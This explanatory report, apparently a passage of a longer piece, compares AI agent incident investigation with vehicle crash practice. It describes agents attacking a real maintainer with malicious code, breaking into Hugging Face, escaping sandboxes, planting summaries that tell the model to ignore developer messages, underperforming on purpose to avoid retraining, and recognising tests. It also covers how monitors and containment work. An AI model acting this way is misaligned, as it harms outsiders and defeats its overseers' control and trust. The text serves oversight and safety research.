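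Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers were not yet sure in August "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", which suggested it mistook them for characters in the exercise. AISI then designed an experiment to test whether that mistake explained the attack.

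### Replaying the run with better information

An agent's transcript can grow too long for the model to process, so software periodically replaces it with a summary from which the model continues. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it and let the model carry on. The procedure resembled the replay of a crash:

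1. They replaced words such as "persona", which wrongly implied that real people were simulated, with neutral ones.
2. They made up to 16 further edits. Some removed misleading clues. Others stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the authorised targets, or that the attack would not lead to the flag.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns without internet access, while a second AI model made up realistic results for its commands.
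4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it direct questions, such as whether an attack would harm a real person.

They ran this 25 times at each of nine edit counts, from 0 to 16, for a total of 225 runs per model. They counted the attack as continuing if the model carried out, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But its attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 edits it continued attacking in every run. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model continued in three of 25 runs.

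Five other models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently continued in situations where they said doing so would harm a real person. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

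The replays put the other models partway through an attack that Mythos 5 had begun. Mythos 5 had already approached the maintainer, and the edited summary still listed submitting malicious code among the next steps. The experiment therefore tested whether a model would stop the attack, rather than why Mythos 5 had started it.

### Why simple ignorance does not explain it

Giving Mythos 5 the information that the maintainer was real changed its answers but not its behaviour. If it had attacked only because it lacked that information, the attacks should have decreased. Similarly, if engineers corrected a car's list of objects and the car still crashed in the replay, they would look for a cause beyond perception.

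Mythos 5 may still have failed to use what it had been told. Of the runs in which the attack continued, only 11 to 57 percent, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. A direct question makes a model address something it might never address while working on a task.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour another explanation, "motivated reasoning", in which the model's conclusions depend partly on whether those conclusions would let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers have one. In 34 percent, it argued that the exercise must be solvable and so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended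 solution. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability does not explain them.

The researchers also point out that all the invalid arguments they saw supported the convenient conclusion. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, so a model arguing for the inconvenient conclusion had valid arguments available and little need for invalid ones. A fairer test would include cases where the convenient conclusion was true.

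Better evidence comes from 25 runs in which the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. Even with all 16 edits in place, as the attack went on, the model answered more often that the maintainer was simulated. The information it came across did not justify this. An AI classifier judged that the information pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and towards a link in only one.

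This drift complicates the main result, which compared the model's behaviour over up to 50 turns with answers it gave at the start. A model might answer correctly at first, then reason its way to the opposite conclusion before doing anything harmful. That would also be a serious failure, but a different one from attacking someone while still acknowledging that they were real.

Alternatively, Mythos 5 may simply have been following the plan in its summary. The edits changed the facts around the plan but left the malicious code on the list of next steps. This would explain why an explicit order not to attack had much more effect than 16 edits. Researchers could test this by removing the plan and keeping everything else.

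Mythos 5 might also have recognised that the replay was simulated and that continuing would harm nobody, but it said in only 9 percent of runs that its tool results might be simulated. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it suspected a simulation much more often.

The underlying cause may be Mythos 5's training. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that it may have shaped the model's answers to direct questions more successfully than its behaviour on long, difficult tasks. They also suspect that it rewarded completing tasks even when the reasoning was unsound, but they had no access to the training records. If they are right, the attack was partly a specification failure, because the model learned what its training rewarded.

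### The part played by the tests

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Use one named vulnerability | Find the flag, and try other methods if the first one fails |
| Permissions | Agents were supposed to be isolated from one another | Internet access was on and cyber safeguards were off |
| Scoring | OpenAI did not check how agents got their flags, but they expected it to | A submission tool reported whether the flag was correct |
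| Solvability | Many agents had impossible tasks | The task was misconfigured and had no apparent solution |

Both tests gave agents tasks they could not legitimately complete. According to Cyber Daily, a cybersecurity news site, AISI said this had pushed the models towards more transgressive solutions. One LessWrong commenter cites METR's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's target programs were impossible to exploit as intended, and calls for the benchmark to be retired. Both attacks might well have been avoided if the tasks had been solvable. The replays did not test this, since none gave Mythos 5 a task it could solve.

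The scoring matters most in the OpenAI case. If the agents had known that nobody would check how they got their flags, they could have submitted them and would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. They mistakenly expected a check, which was understandable because the benchmark's published code includes one, as another commenter pointed out. Expecting a stricter scorer did not stop them from cheating and seems to have led them to cheat in a worse way.

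The wording was looser in AISI's test. The instructions listed networks that were in or out of scope, but neither list mentioned strangers on the internet. AISI had not told the models to avoid social engineering. It said that previously "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as intended. The replays suggest that an explicit ban would have stopped most attacks, since Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of the 25 runs with such a ban. A ban might work even better in the original instructions, where developers would normally put it.

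The missing ban was a specification failure, but it does not fully explain the attack. In the replays, Mythos 5 continued even when told in the summary that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets. OpenAI's agents had a narrowly worded task and recognised that they were going beyond it. Neither incident looks like an ordinary capability failure, because both sets of agents could identify the limit they broke.

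The attack on the maintainer clearly could not have happened without internet access. AISI accepted some responsibility, saying that "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree. But internet access explains how Mythos 5 could reach the maintainer, not why it attacked.

### The developers' explanations

OpenAI stresses in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype not intended for release. That description does not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in and also acted without authorisation in AISI's test.

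Anthropic at first emphasised the testing, saying in August that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about evaluating capable agents safely. By October it was calling Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", Bot Mutiny reported.

Anthropic had also investigated similar incidents in its own tests. It had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. Claude's ignorance is a better excuse in these incidents, because its instructions were false. Even so, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards concluding that its targets were simulated. Anthropic also found that its monitoring software would probably have missed the behaviour in one incident, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. METR has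 agreed to investigate these incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models attack less because their training improved or because they have become better at noticing tests. AISI's main evidence comes from 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting after a series of failed attempts. The last column shows the main reason models gave for not going through with an attack.

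| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
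| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2 percent of the runs AISI checked for this, and Anthropic's newer models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-5.5's score of zero is not very reassuring either, because obstacles stopped it more often than a judgement that an attack would be wrong did. GPT-6 Astra's results are ambiguous because it correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked believing that nobody could get hurt.

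## Which vehicle investigation practices could work for AI agents

Crash investigators rely on recorded data, on rules that make companies report crashes, on bodies that can demand evidence, and on later checks that a repair worked. Developers of AI agents have begun to copy all four practices, but mostly voluntarily and under rules they set themselves.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries. They look for causes in the system (training, standing instructions and the code around the model), the context (the task, tools and available information) and what they call cognitive errors, which are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Calling these errors cognitive does not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

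### Keeping the evidence

For an agent, the equivalent of a car's log is everything that went into and came out of the model: instructions, text returned by tools, written reasoning and commands. Ezell and colleagues want developers to log the surrounding software too, because that software may have cut off an error message before it reached the model. They also ask for the exact model version, settings such as the random seed, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident. Without these details, nobody can properly rerun the incident. Investigators also need access to the model, which METR lacked after the Hugging Face break-in.

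Developers already keep much of this, though not always for long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can have nothing stored. Ford took a month to learn of the Philadelphia crash, and agent incidents can surface much later. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident from October 2025. If a developer first noticed such an incident after 11 months, a log kept for 30 days would already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be worse, such as when an agent can spend a user's money.

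An agent may also be able to alter the record. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a model that wrote summaries to continue from later and included instructions to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Developers therefore need to keep both the original text and the summary where the agent cannot edit them.

The main objection is privacy, because an agent with access to someone's email leaves a far more intimate log than a car does. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that removing names does not fully solve this. Ezell and colleagues would put redacted logs in the incident report and show the complete ones only to investigators. European law will require record-keeping for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but the requirement for stand-alone systems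 now starts on December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### What developers must report

NHTSA's order requires companies to report events such as air bag deployments, whether or not they know the cause. An equivalent for agents could list events that a developer can observe, such as an agent entering a system without permission or permanently destroying data. The AI laws passed so far set a much higher threshold for reporting.

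California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour.

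Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in, so it could probably qualify only under the deception clause. Even then, lawyers could dispute whether it materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that wiped a small company's files would almost certainly not qualify.

A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model (Goodwin, 2025). It does not have to identify a cause, and companies may write very little when a rule asks only for plain language, as California's disengagement reports showed.

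The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. A draft code of practice cited by Ezell and colleagues also asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which is much closer to what an investigator needs. However, the EU had not explained how to do the analysis. The law is also not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems". Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

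OpenAI's voluntary policy also covers less serious cases. Any employee can flag a case, and the company aims to publish straightforward ones within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving third parties, have no such target, and OpenAI decides which category each case falls into. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses. This is a serious gap, because an agent's attempt to delete a database is as informative about its behaviour when it fails for lack of permission as when it succeeds.

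### Investigators from outside

METR could examine only what its agreement with OpenAI allowed. To match the NTSB, an investigator of agent incidents would need its own funding, the power to set its scope and demand evidence, and the right to run the model. Ezell and colleagues propose secure programmes that would let investigators examine or query the model involved, on the developer's premises if necessary.

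In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure on-site environment. The assessment protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This should help outsiders better understand OpenAI's systems before something goes wrong, but they still depend on OpenAI for access.

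Staff also have to feel able to talk to outsiders. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI abruptly dismissed all three of them and that this has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter gives one side of a dispute and does not establish that OpenAI dismissed them for working with outsiders. Even so, if a company's staff become more guarded, an investigator who relies on goodwill can do little about it, whereas the NTSB can summon witnesses in its investigations.

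The EU's AI Office comes closest to having the power to compel developers to provide information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. But the office is a regulator, like NHTSA, so a company that answers candidly may be giving it evidence against itself. That risk is lower with the NTSB. An independent investigator would still need the developer's help, since even the NTSB depended on Uber and Ford for data.

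### Checking the repair

NHTSA can open a recall query when it doubts that a recall remedy is adequate. No public body routinely reviews fixes to AI agents this way, but developers can rerun an incident to test a fix far more easily than a carmaker can restage a crash.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model that kept finding ways out of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviewed whole sequences of actions and tested it by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence about the monitor but weaker evidence about the model, because a monitor can stop bad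 actions without making the model less likely to attempt them.

OpenAI acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. One clean rerun is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked. If an agent deletes protected files in 5 percent of runs, it has a 28 percent chance (0.95²⁵) of deleting none in 25 reruns, even without a repair. That chance first falls below 5 percent at 59 reruns.

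The reruns should also vary the situation. *AIR* (2026), which evaluates an incident response system for several kinds of agent, counts an incident as eradicated if the system writes a rule that prevents the same incident in future runs. Waymo's school bus repair might have met that standard despite the January failure, which happened in a different way.

A safety case would help by recording which claim each repair is meant to restore. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, as new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of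 capability.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers the path from training to release. According to a news report in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review to move from research to staff use and then to public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. If any safeguard fails, the company investigates even if no one was harmed.

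Claims about containment are easier to check than claims about what a model will try to do. On September 20, an agent in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company has since added two independent layers of blocking, an automatic stop, and a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Its strongest models keep trying to break the containment. An outside auditor could test all of these safeguards by deliberately causing a leak and timing the response.

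### Inability or the wrong objective

Fixing an agent itself requires knowing why it misbehaved, and its behaviour may suggest the wrong reason. OpenAI found that its long-running models were worse at remembering instructions late in a task. An agent that breaks a rule it was given hours earlier may seem to be pursuing its own goal when it has actually lost track of the rule. Training the models to remember instructions helped them follow those instructions, which suggests that the problem was partly a capability failure.

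The opposite case is goal misgeneralization, in which a competent system pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

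This failure fits neither of the categories used for cars. The reward was correct, so the developers had required the right thing, and the agent was able to reach the coin. One could call it a specification failure in the training data, which never distinguished the coin from the end of the level. However it is classified, investigators can test for it by finding two things that always went together in training, separating them, and observing which one the agent pursues.

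Another approach is to change the incentive while keeping the difficulty fixed. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave models multiplication questions along with documents describing the consequences of their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99 percent right when it had a reason to do well. When it read that scoring above 50 percent would lead developers to remove its knowledge of arithmetic, it got 34 percent right. Inability cannot explain the drop, because the questions were no harder.

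Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether models fail consistently or at random. They sampled at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance, from 0 (the same mistake every time) to 1 (no consistent mistake).

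Suppose an agent should keep four files but deletes one in every run. Each file scores 1 if the agent deletes it and 0 if not, so the total squared error is 1 per run. If the agent always deletes the same file, the average score is 1 for that file and 0 for the others, and all of the error is bias. If it picks a file at random each time, the average score is 0.25 for every file. The squared bias is then 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, the variance is 0.75, and the error-incoherence is 0.75.

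Hägele and colleagues found that errors on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions became more random as models reasoned longer or took more actions. On the hardest questions, larger models in one family tended to make more random errors, though that trend was noisy. The researchers tested models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

An investigator can rerun an agent 30 times to see whether a deletion was a fluke. But a consistent error doesn't prove that the agent had the wrong objective, because an agent that always misreads the same badly formatted list will make the same mistake every time. Random errors don't prove inability either, since a model can have two conflicting objectives and follow each some of the time.

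### An agent that deletes the wrong files

In a hypothetical case, a researcher asks an agent to free up 200 GB on a shared drive by deleting old experiments, but to keep anything a forthcoming paper uses. A text file lists the experiments the paper uses, including run 17. The experiments the paper doesn't use take up only 150 GB, and run 17 takes up 80 GB. The agent deletes those experiments and run 17, then reports that it has finished.

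An investigator would first need a copy of the drive as it was beforehand, which a backup might provide. The reruns should start before the agent has made a plan, unlike the replays of Mythos 5.

| Possible cause | Records to examine | Change in the rerun | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading: the agent missed run 17 on the list | The list exactly as it reached the model, and any reasoning about run 17 | State plainly that the paper uses run 17 | The agent keeps run 17 |
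| Poor planning: it knew the paper used run 17 but issued a command that also covered it | The commands, their order and their output | Make the agent preview what each command will delete | It keeps run 17, though stating the fact alone had not helped |
| Ambiguous instruction: nobody had said which requirement came first | The whole conversation and the developer's standing instructions | Add "if you can't free 200 GB without those files, stop and tell me" | It stops and reports the conflict |
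| Wrongly trained objective: training had rewarded hitting targets at any cost | Training and reward records, and logs of other tasks with targets | Swap the sizes of run 17 and an unneeded 20 GB run | It keeps run 17 only when the target no longer requires deleting it, even with every other correction in place |

The swap in the last row raises the total size of the unneeded experiments to 210 GB, so the agent can reach the target honestly. It still has to read the same list and sort the same number of runs, so the task is about as hard as before and only the incentive has changed.

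Suppose the agent deletes run 17 in 24 of 30 reruns of the original task. It does so in 23 after the plain statement, 22 once the preview is added, and 21 once the instruction is also made clearer. If it then deletes run 17 in only two of 30 after the swap, misreading and ambiguity are poor explanations. The agent was able to keep the file and knew that it should. To find out how training produced this tendency, the developer would have to examine the reward records and perhaps retrain the model with a penalty for lost files.

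If the clearer instruction had cut the deletions from 22 to one, the investigator could reasonably attribute the failure to the request. But it would be wrong to blame the user alone, since a developer can also require an agent to ask before deleting anything it cannot restore.

### Where agents differ from cars

A language model has no separate perception stage, so an investigator has no equivalent of a car's object list to compare with the actual scene. End-to-end driving systems pose the same difficulty, so the difference is more between older and newer designs than between cars and agents. As a partial substitute for that comparison, Ezell and colleagues suggest treating failures of observation, understanding, decision and action as hypotheses to test. Most of an agent's input is text, which an investigator can read and edit much more easily than a lidar scan. The model's written reasoning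 also helps, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always reflect how the model arrived at its action.

Open-ended tasks are a bigger problem. Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only where a task had a well-defined target, and "tidy up this drive" has many acceptable outcomes. Planning a car's path does too, but crash investigators can still assign failures because they can agree on what the car must not do. Investigators of agents could likewise concentrate on forbidden outcomes, such as leaving the authorised systems or destroying the only copy of something. Developers can also restrict an agent's tools and permissions, much as they restrict a car to certain roads. An equivalent of crashes per mile is harder to find, because an hour spent summarising documents carries very different risks from an hour with administrator access.

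An agent's user writes part of its specification, whereas a robotaxi passenger chooses little more than the destination. OpenAI describes instructing a model to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, when a benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox so that it could reach GitHub. The conflict explains why the model chose GitHub, but not why it broke out of the sandbox. A developer that blames its users for such conflicts is in much the same position as Ford, which left drivers to respond to vehicles its cruise control ignored. The developer should at least have specified whose instructions take priority and what the agent does when it cannot satisfy them all.

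Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. A car's braking does not normally depend on whether the pedestrian is a dummy, although Volkswagen did program diesel cars to detect emissions tests. Nobody has to program an agent to do this. GPT-6 Astra, for example, often recognised the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. A replay's results, good or bad, might therefore not carry over to real work.

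Investigators can reduce this problem by building replays from real logs and by running some versions that tell the model it is in a test. If the model then behaves differently, they can't trust the replay. Unchanged behaviour is only weak evidence that they can, because the model may have treated both versions as tests. The best check is to keep monitoring the repaired agent in ordinary use, as NHTSA did with Waymo's cars after the school bus recall, and to count how often it meets the situation in which it failed.
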